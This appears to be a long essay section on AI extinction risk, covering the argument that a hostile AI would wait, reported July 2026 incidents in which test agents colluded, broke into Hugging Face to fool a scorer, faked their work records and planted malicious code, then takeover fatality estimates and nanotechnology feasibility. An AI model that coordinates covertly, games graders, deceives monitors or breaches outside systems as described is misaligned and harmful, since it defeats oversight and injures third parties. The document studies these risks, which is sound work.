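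Defenders of (c) can answer both points, though neither answer is secure. Uneven abilities lead to failed attempts only if judgement is one of the weak ones. An AI with excellent judgement and weak practical skills would be especially patient. An AI also doesn't need to survive retraining if its successor shares its aims. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance later, waiting is the better choice even if there is only a one in eight chance that the next model will carry on the plan. The strength of this answer depends on whether AI systems will hand their projects on to one another, and until the summer of 2026 there was little evidence either way.

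### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards it uses for its public products.

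Two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

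According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Over the following week, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

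Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to work out the answer to any task. But the agents believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't reached through the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts of the motive were incomplete, such as Fortune's (2026) report at the end of July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test.

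OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. OpenAI still lists the search for solutions online as a primary cause of the incident, but it agrees that many agents continued the attack because of the imagined check and gained nothing from it. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers because of a test that many of them could not pass honestly. Most of the tasks they discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible by the intended route.

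Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had a similar incident. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet from 25 to 28 July, during ten of its 122 runs of hacking challenges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly shared software project and invented online identities to win approval for the code.

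The human in charge of the project rejected the code. Scientific American reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything, and that they also sent malicious files to real people. The institute knows of no real-world harm. According to its technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

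### What the incidents do to the argument

The July agents could break into a technology company but were nowhere near able to take over the world. If "frightening damage" means damage that alarms experts and makes the news, then (1) is false for current systems, because there is a range of ability in which AI can do such damage without being able to take over the world. The incidents don't show how wide that range is for damage on the scale of a catastrophe.

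The range could still span only a short time. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that within six months, agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She thinks such an operation could then draw in later, more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gradually gain control of how the company builds new AI. If governments and armed forces depended on those systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power.

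Compared with the cheating six months earlier, the July incident felt to her more than halfway to a takeover. This is only an impression, since nobody can measure that distance, and the later steps of her scenario require much more than hacking skill. But if she is roughly right, less than a year may separate the first serious break-ins from systems that can hide from their makers. That would leave little time for intermediate-sized failures.

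The events of July give premise (2) mixed support. The agents didn't wait, but they had no reason to, because their aim was a good mark on a test and each agent's run would soon end. In the model's terms, acting now was their only chance, so their behaviour doesn't refute the prediction that an AI bent on taking over the world would be patient. It does show that an AI can do alarming things for a short-term aim, and the waiting argument gives no reason to expect such an AI to hold back.

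The agents also showed poor judgement, which matters for (2). They were skilled enough to find previously unknown security flaws, yet they spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. Critics of (c) describe this kind of uneven ability. An AI that so badly misjudges how its own test is marked could also misjudge its chances of taking over the world.

Yet the agents made the mistake together, which supports the reply about copies. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single OpenAI research model, and the false belief about the scorer was widespread among them. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% joined in. A few refused, one of them calling the break-in "clearly unethical". So a thousand copies of one model wouldn't all act alike, but their decisions would be far from independent. The chance that at least one attacks too early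 is between the 0.5% and the 99% calculated above, probably well away from either end.

The incident also bears on whether an AI must survive long enough to finish its own project. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed the work of hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Systems that behave like this can pursue a project for longer than any one of them exists, so frequent replacement may put less pressure on a hostile AI to act early than critics of the waiting argument suppose. However, these agents cooperated easily because OpenAI had given them all the same kind of task. A successor trained to have different aims might not cooperate.

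The agents came closest to Bostrom's story in their use of deception. At least a fifth of them showed an interest in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had successfully faked. Wherever the investigators saw an agent's reasons for this, the agent was trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Cotra writes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, but easily could have if they had been thinking about human investigators. So nobody observed a treacherous turn in July, though the agents showed some of the skills it would require.

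As for conclusion (3), no investigator reported an attempt to take over the world, so nobody has seen one fail. The attack on Hugging Face partly succeeded. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

All of this is provisional. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them. They also didn't study whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse, which may be the most important question for (c).

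### Why none of this was a catastrophe

The July agents harmed computer systems and exposed private data. To kill 800 million people, an AI would need a physical means, such as a pathogen, nuclear weapons or, in some predictions, nanotechnology, and some reason to use it. Mass killing would not have helped the July agents get good marks, which was their goal.

The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks, and removed safeguards. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model attacks its surroundings during the same tasks, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold. The AISI tests were also hacking challenges, and the institute had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with attacks. Such behaviour is therefore much less likely in everyday use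 than the test results suggest. This is less reassuring about the risk of a catastrophe, because companies will always have to test their most capable systems, and the control failed during a test.

The incidents therefore weigh heavily against the broad version of (c). Anyone who said in 2020 that AI systems would do no alarming harm until they could take over was wrong. But the incidents count for very little against the narrow version, because people would see incidents like these whether misaligned AI caused thousands of break-ins and then one takeover, or the damage grew steadily from break-ins to blackouts to mass deaths. Only a failure of intermediate size would favour the second pattern, and none has happened yet.

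### Did it work as a warning?

Kokotajlo counts an event as a warning shot only if it changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed the danger. That standard is very hard to meet, and the commenter who answered him doubted that even Covid-19 met it as a warning about worse pandemics. Under a looser definition, a warning shot is any case in which misaligned AI does obvious harm in the real world. The Hugging Face breach easily meets this definition, and OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

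OpenAI responded by locking away the model mainly responsible, delaying major training runs, and moving staff to security and safety work. It now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. If the monitoring raises a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published its account in late August.

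However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several smaller warnings. Agents first left each other messages in May, and a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access late that month. The people who handled a related breakdown in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, the tests resumed, and the agents soon built another board. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody was running such monitoring on these tests.

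This record partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote in 2025 that people had met every warning so far with "a collective shrug". They listed models that cheated, deceived their developers, or tried blackmail in laboratory tests, and expected each slightly more competent escape attempt to seem like old news. The signs in May got a similar response, but the breach in July drew a reaction, at least from the company responsible, so it seems that a large enough incident can still get one.

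They also predicted that people would learn the wrong lesson from a disaster involving a weak AI. Companies, they suggested, might argue that the solution is a more intelligent AI, or one that helps with defence. OpenAI's measures don't fit that prediction, since they include slowing development when safety requires it. But most of them are meant to catch agents that misbehave openly. The July agents wrote down what they were doing and why, and an AI that was waiting until it could win might not. Training models to stop the behaviour that monitors catch could leave in place the behaviour they miss, which is how the commenter expected patient failures to outlast the rest. Cotra fears for similar reasons that July may have been the last clear warning. Later groups of agents could hide their actions better, and companies could cover up the problem.

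The effect of a warning may depend less on the event than on what people were already prepared to do. Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples. Covid-19 killed millions, and many people suspected that a laboratory accident had caused it, but governments largely allowed research that makes viruses more dangerous to continue. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

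If warnings do work, they affect the comparison between extinction and lesser disasters. Suppose the chance of extinction by AI is 10% if nothing alarming happens first. If an alarming failure has a 50% chance of happening, and the response to it would halve the risk, the overall chance of extinction falls to 7.5%. The failure could be one that kills no one, like the one at Hugging Face, in which case it would add nothing to the chance of a lesser catastrophe. People who expect many small failures therefore have a reason to lower their estimate of the chance of extinction, but only as far as they trust governments and companies to respond well.

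## Would an AI takeover leave survivors?

Even if every attempt by AI systems to seize power either failed with little effect or succeeded completely, a successful takeover would cause extinction only if it also killed everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of something else. Human conquerors rarely killed everybody they defeated, largely because they wanted subjects, taxes and workers. An AI that can run its own factories needs none of these, so the history of conquest is a poor guide to what it would do.

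### The argument from indifference

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. An AI with any large project could finish sooner by using the energy in living things. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of living matter gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. The AI would also want the Sun's energy, and if it surrounded the Sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for human bodies.

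Soares argues that an AI could take materials from both the Earth and space, so the far larger supply in space would give it no reason to leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their book's online supplement. Humans destroy chimpanzees' forests for land and wood, even though people already have plenty of land. The AI would also start out on Earth, so it would strip the Earth first.

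An AI with modest aims might not be safe either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one whose only goal is for a particular car to be red. It could still use endless resources to make sure the car was red and to stop anyone from repainting it.

Soares also makes an argument that doesn't depend on resources. People who built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on Soares's post. He thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The danger from a rival therefore matters most during or just after a takeover, when the AI isn't yet secure.

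The two sides agree that an AI that took over and had no reason to spare people would kill everyone, but they disagree about whether it would have some reason, however weak. Ryan Greenblatt thinks it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He accepts, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that AI systems with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would do so, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Soares says that his post is only about an AI that doesn't care at all.

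### The price of sparing humanity

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because the amount is small. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, about $77, which Arnault won't send you just because he can afford it.

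But leaving the Earth its sunlight is more like declining to kill a stranger for $77 than like giving $77 away, and most billionaires would refuse to kill for that. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference for sparing people or for getting rid of them would decide the outcome.

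Greenblatt expects delay to account for most of what an AI would lose by keeping humans alive. The universe is expanding, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies. Building shelters and moving people into them would probably delay its growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. It might still boil the oceans while the survivors were in the shelters.

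### Greenblatt's three causes of death

Even very slight concern for people could be enough for an AI to save them from *industrial expansion*, because doing so would take so little of its resources. Greenblatt allows for exceptions. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to it. It might never get round to such a minor goal, much as large organisations neglect cheap things that nobody there cares much about. Or several AI systems might be racing one another, in which case a few days' delay would barely reduce what they gained as a group, but a system that waited while its rivals didn't could lose most of its share. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

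An AI's slight concern for people does much less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. If killing most people would raise the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up 1% of everything it hopes to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. An AI that was sure of winning would have no such reason to kill, so Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill more people during a takeover.

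The remaining cause is *an active preference for killing people*, or for changing them so much that they might as well be dead. Humans appear often in the material AI systems learn from, so a system could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks such harmful preferences are unlikely, but a strong one would outweigh a slight preference for keeping people alive.

His estimates all assume that a takeover has happened:

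| Cause | Many or most people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Active wish to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | A quarter of people die on average | 5% |

(The figures for the takeover itself also assume that industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone.)

Greenblatt's 25% for industrial expansion starts from an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive and a 20% chance that a slight reason fails to save them. Together, these give about a 70% chance that the AI has such a reason and that it saves them. He also gives a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to use over a thousandth of its resources on people, which lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%. A small allowance for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly brings the danger down to roughly 25%.

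If the three causes are independent, the figures in the last column combine to about 23%, and Greenblatt rounds the chance of extinction to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of humanity that dies is

25% + (75% × 35%) = 25% + 26% ≈ 50%

Greenblatt's estimates are guesses, and he has changed them several times. In comments on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about a third, and then to perhaps 20%. Later, in the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised the chance that industrial expansion causes something like extinction from 15% to about 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, this would raise the chance of extinction after a takeover to about a third.

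Yudkowsky and Soares would still find that far too low. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they don't claim to be certain. They compare their book's title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though there is a small chance a doctor could save the friend.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

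A reader of Greenblatt's post accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at 10% to 15% at most. Since Greenblatt agrees that people die if the AI has no reason to spare them, this one change means at least 85% of takeovers would lead to extinction, more than three times his estimate.

The reader argued mainly that to make an AI care about real people, rather than a poor imitation of them, its makers would have to succeed at much of what they are trying to do. If they had succeeded that well, there would be no takeover. Greenblatt thinks such concern could arise without much effort. People give some weight to the wishes of other intelligent beings, although nobody designed them to, and he thinks AI systems are reasonably likely to pick up something similar from ordinary commercial training. The human example shows that such concern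 is possible, but it is weak evidence about AI because people evolved among others whose help they needed.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that an AI's slight concern for humans might not lead it to spare anyone. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a living Earth to a dead one could likewise prefer an extra galaxy to either. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, the kind that makes someone give up a billionth of their wealth however rich they become. Few people would kill everyone on Earth in exchange for a galaxy, even if they could do a great deal of good with it. This answers the objection only if AI systems would refuse such a trade too. An AI that cared only about how much of something the universe ended up containing would put all its resources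 into that, as the buyer does with peaches.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, arguing that an AI's concern for people would get mixed up with everything else it wanted. People who love nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the technology, and an AI that liked humans might similarly alter people to suit its taste. It might also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

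Part of this dispute is about what counts as death. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but he would say it had killed people if it replaced them with an improved copy. Greenblatt also counts a change as death if people would consider it as bad as death. They differ more over how often an AI that cared slightly would do such things. Some commenters questioned how Greenblatt treats uploading, in which an AI scans people's brains and runs them as computer programs. He doesn't count it as death if the people consent, or would be content with it after reflection. Many people would disagree, though he says counting all uploads without informed consent as deaths wouldn't change his numbers much.

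Greenblatt's optimism rests on trade as well as kindness. He attributes perhaps 60% of it to trade, meaning that somebody else might reward the AI for sparing humanity. The AI might one day meet aliens who care about people, or it might suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers reward AI systems that behave well. The simulation idea goes back at least to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, according to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In a more abstract version of trade, called acausal trade, the AI cooperates with distant beings it can never contact, because it expects them to reason in the same way and do the same for it.

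One commenter compared these arguments to Pascal's wager with several gods. If unknown beings might offer an AI something for living humans, others might offer more for frozen ones. No experiment bears on these arguments, yet the estimate depends heavily on them. In the LessWrong discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough about humans to spare them, apart from any trade, at about 35%. Someone who accepts that figure and gives trade no weight should put the chance of extinction after a takeover at roughly 65%, more than twice his original 25%.

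### Why the deaths might cluster at two extremes

An average of 50% dead is compatible with very different beliefs. Half of humanity might die in every takeover, or everyone might die in half of them and nobody in the rest. John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt on LessWrong, expects something much closer to the second pattern. He gives these probabilities for what superintelligence will do to humanity:

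| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

These figures also include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, and Greenblatt expects 50%.

Levin puts most of his probability at the two extremes and very little in between, which is the two-peaked pattern that (c) predicts for misaligned AI. His numbers imply that if superintelligence causes a catastrophe, there is at least a 78% chance that it kills 99% or more of humanity (29 divided by 37). This is a minimum because some of the 8% is for death tolls too small to count as catastrophes. But Levin's estimate leaves out people who use weaker AI to make weapons, so it isn't directly comparable with forecasts for AI as a whole.

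Levin argues that if the oceans began to boil, people would fight back, and would either stop the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die by accident while the rest survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without mass killing, but not enough to prevent billions of deaths afterwards. Levin thinks few AI systems would fall in that range. This is a good argument against Greenblatt's middle cases if people are still able to fight. If the AI already controls the armies and factories, resistance may be hopeless, in which case the AI has no need to exterminate anyone.

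Levin also compares humanity to a patient whose body copes with an illness until it suddenly can't. Hospitals keep deaths low during a pandemic until too many patients arrive, and an army protects civilians until it loses. In both cases, deaths can then rise very fast. But even when hospitals are overwhelmed, not every infected person dies, so his examples explain a sudden jump in deaths better than a jump all the way to extinction.

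His comparison with air accidents has a similar weakness. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers. But passengers are all in the same crash, while people are spread across the planet. The comparison works for an AI that makes the whole Earth uninhabitable, but much less well for one that spreads a disease.

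Levin's last argument is that a rogue AI may not rationally weigh the downsides of sparing people. He says that when AI systems defy humans today, they have usually taken on a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious character, and that a superintelligence that did so might kill everyone even at great risk to itself. The Hugging Face agents fit this description only partly. They were confused about the scorer, but they pursued good marks fairly methodically, and nobody reported that they wanted to hurt anyone.

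### What the survivors would have left

Greenblatt estimates that some people would survive in three quarters of AI takeovers, perhaps in shelters, on a spoiled Earth or as computer programs. These takeovers would still be existential catastrophes if the AI systems kept power permanently.

People don't always count disempowerment as "doom". In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of December 2025 polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not. The sample is tiny, but it shows how two people could agree on what will happen and still give very different probabilities of "doom".

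The possibility of survivors affects claim (a) by making extinction less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of takeover and a 3% chance of a recoverable catastrophe from any cause. If every takeover kills everyone, extinction is more than three times as likely as a recoverable catastrophe, and (a) is true. If only a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, the chance of extinction is 2.5%, and (a) is false. The remaining 7.5% is the chance of permanent rule by AI, which is neither extinction nor a recoverable catastrophe.

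Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, reached a similar division by a different method. He based his starting probabilities, which he called rough, on past events that an AI takeover or extinction might resemble. On those figures, the expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the chance of human extinction.

Greenblatt doesn't think the number of survivors should greatly affect what people do. He thinks a takeover would probably make the long-run future much worse whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. Levin agrees that their disagreement matters little in practice for most people who hold views like theirs. It matters much more to someone who mainly cares whether they and their family will live.

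### Ways to die without a takeover

AI could also help to kill everyone without taking over. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five routes to "omnicide", which it defines as the killing of all or almost all humans. It sorts them by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrates each with a story.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | AI takeover? |
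|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over most work and politics. Solar panels replace farms, and people starve. | Borderline |
| States | Drone armies retaliate automatically until a border conflict becomes a world war. | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff. | No |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out. | No |
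| AI systems | AI systems seize the internet and many robots, win a war, and later use the survivors as raw material. | Yes |

The starvation story is a borderline case of takeover because the robots gain their power lawfully, and many people welcome this at first. By the time farming collapses, humans have too little money or political power to save it. The waiting argument has little bearing on this story because the AI doesn't need to hide its aims and wait for a chance to strike.

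Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how likely any route is. Their five categories cover every possible case only because a mass killing is either intended or not, and the list of who might intend it is broad. Not all of their stories end in extinction. The drone war kills "almost all humans", and the company's pathogen kills most. Remote groups might survive either one, and with no AI in charge they could try to rebuild. These routes therefore add to the chance of a lesser catastrophe as well as extinction.

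In the story where AI systems take over, the survivors live pleasantly for a time, and many fall in love with machines built to keep them calm. The AI systems kill them only after building an economy that can run without them. Counting survivors soon after a takeover could therefore be misleading, which is why Greenblatt's extinction estimate includes deaths that the takeover causes up to 300 years later.

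## Nanotechnology and the idea of a sudden, complete victory

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an AI takeover, the AI systems kill the last people only once an economy of machines can run without human help. To outlive humanity, any AI would need another source of the electricity, cooling and spare parts that people now supply to its computers. If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, the power stations would stop, and the AI would probably stop working soon after.

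Molecular nanotechnology is the best-known proposed solution. It would use microscopic machines that could copy themselves and build things by placing molecules exactly where a design calls for them. An AI with this technology would not need human workers, factories or power plants. It could prepare in secret, then strike everywhere at once, reaching people in submarines and Antarctic stations as easily as people in cities. Claim (c), that misaligned AI causes few partial disasters, would then be easy to believe. Without such a tool, an AI would depend on people during a long build-up, and they might notice and resist, or be harmed by a failed attempt.

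### What Drexler proposed

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Baum (2003) recounts in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Drexler imagined devices, called assemblers, that could build anything with absolute precision and no pollution. Chemists normally mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random, but an assembler would control which bonds form by holding one reactive molecule against another at a chosen spot. Drexler also warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

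Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), describes a nanofactory that would fit on a desk. Tiny devices join molecular parts, conveyors carry the results to larger devices, and computers control the process. Drexler argues that such a factory would be extremely productive, because moving parts a million times smaller can work a million times as often. It could also build another nanofactory. If each nanofactory took a day to copy itself, one would become more than eight billion in 33 days, about one for every person alive.

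A nanofactory would still need electrical power, cooling, and a simple raw material such as natural gas or propane, according to *What is a Nanofactory?* by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of scientists who tried to develop one. An AI with a million nanofactories would therefore depend on the human economy until it had used them to build its own power plants and gas supply.

Drexler wrote in 2003 that his nanofactories contained no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Predictions of sudden extinction usually involve machines much closer to those swarms, able to live on air and sunlight. The extreme version is "grey goo", in which self-copying machines consume the Earth's resources. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, somebody would have to design such machines deliberately, and it is highly uncertain whether anyone could. The need for deliberate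 design makes an accident unlikely, but it is less reassuring about a hostile AI.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought assemblers were impossible. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in 2001, he asked how soon nanometre-scale robots would arrive and answered "never". He argued that a tool made of atoms would have fingers too fat to place single atoms precisely, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. A scientist interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* compared the task to laying bricks, which requires fingers smaller than the bricks and a way to let go of them.

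Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, do precise chemistry without gripping every atom, because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley agreed that an enzyme-like tool could do this. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented his agreement as a change of position.

But Smalley thought that Drexler now faced a worse problem, which was that enzymes work only in water and so can't build anything that water would destroy. Living things, he noted, have never made steel or a crystal of silicon. He thought an assembler that used water could make little that life doesn't already make, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

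Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Machines would hold the molecules in position and keep them apart until needed, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that you can't get the right reaction just by pushing two molecules together, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He suspected that only a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

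Neither man proved his case. Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to Drexler's actual design, but Drexler had no working assembler to support his calculations. The foundation Open Philanthropy (2014) interviewed the scientist Adam Marblestone and recorded in its notes that molecular manufacturing appeared compatible in principle with the known laws of physics. Many impractical projects, such as a bridge across the Atlantic, also meet that standard. The foundation's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reported little consensus about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive.

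### Diamondoid bacteria

The best-known extinction scenario that uses this idea is Yudkowsky's. In the version quoted by titotal (2023) in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, an AI builds microscopic machines from a diamond-like material. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world, enter people's blood, and kill everyone at a set time. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and probably better.

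titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. The phrase has no scientific origin. The scenario it describes is older than the tweet. In a version quoted in the LessWrong discussion of titotal's post, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an AI works out how proteins fold, then uses made-to-order proteins to build a series of better and better machines.

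Yudkowsky expects designed machines to outdo bacteria because living tissue breaks at its weakest points. A protein is a long folded chain, and he compares the weak forces that hold the folds together to static cling. In a diamond, strong bonds lock every atom in place. He argues that evolution didn't build animals from diamond because it can make only small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself. An engineer can add a wheel and its bearing at the same time, but each is useless without the other, which is why biologists know of only about three cases in which evolution produced a freely rotating wheel.

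In a follow-up post, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, titotal objected that strong bonds hold a protein's chain together and sometimes pin its folds. The weaker forces are also useful, because they let an enzyme grip a molecule and then release it. Commenters added that ordinary diamond cracks more easily than bone, though some engineered diamonds are tougher than both. One physicist guessed that the best possible carbon material would beat bone, tooth or spider silk by less than a factor of ten.

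That could still be a large advantage, but the strength of the material matters less to (c) than the dispute suggests, since viruses kill people without being hard. It matters more whether the machines could feed and copy themselves in the open, without a factory. *grey goo is unlikely*, a post about the physical limits on such machines, raises a more relevant problem, that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Yudkowsky's machines would avoid the shortage by using only elements found in air, but they would then have to work without the metals that living cells depend on.

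### How far the experiments got

The Nanofactory Collaboration began work in the early 2000s with a four-step plan: learn to place atoms on diamond, assemble complex structures, run many assembly tools at once, and build a nanofactory. Its members hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, they never completed the first step.

Almost all of their work was theoretical. In one study they simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bonds them to it and pulls away. The pair could stick to the tool and come away with it, which is a form of Smalley's sticky fingers problem. In the simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five and one tipped with silicon failed every time. The tools could also fuse with one another, which would be a serious problem for a factory that needed huge numbers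 of them side by side. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time in a more detailed simulation, but titotal doubted this.

Only one team of experimenters joined the project. Its leader, the physicist Philip Moriarty, had criticised the idea in detail before he agreed to test it. His team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of the surface. Without a clear image, they could not have told whether they had placed an atom. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch with the tip of a probe.

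Moriarty told titotal that science was a "long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers had been moving single atoms across surfaces for 33 years, but nobody had used a probe to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that at the current pace nanofactories would take at least another 60 years, if they were possible at all.

Nanotechnology enthusiasts have often been far too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010, and Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected it to be in use against poverty and disease by the 2020s. Metaculus forecasters now treat nanotechnology as a negligible cause of catastrophe this century. Some work may still be continuing, since one commenter on LessWrong had heard of two or three private companies pursuing it.

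Other kinds of molecular engineering have done much better. Chemists have built a molecular arm, powered by changes in the surrounding liquid, that picks up a cargo, moves it and puts it down. Researchers can fold DNA into boxes and spheres, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. These machines use floppy molecules in water, as living things do, and Smalley predicted that molecular machines would be limited to roughly this approach.

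### What a superintelligence might add

Kokotajlo accepted much of this history but thought the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years where human scientists could not. In his 2023 reply to titotal, he put the chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory-like technology at about 50%, which he called a wild guess, and the chance that it would use diamond-like material at 5%. He argued that Yudkowsky's failure to guess the right design was very weak evidence against such technology, because people in the nineteenth century could have predicted many later inventions, such as the aeroplane, without knowing how to build them.

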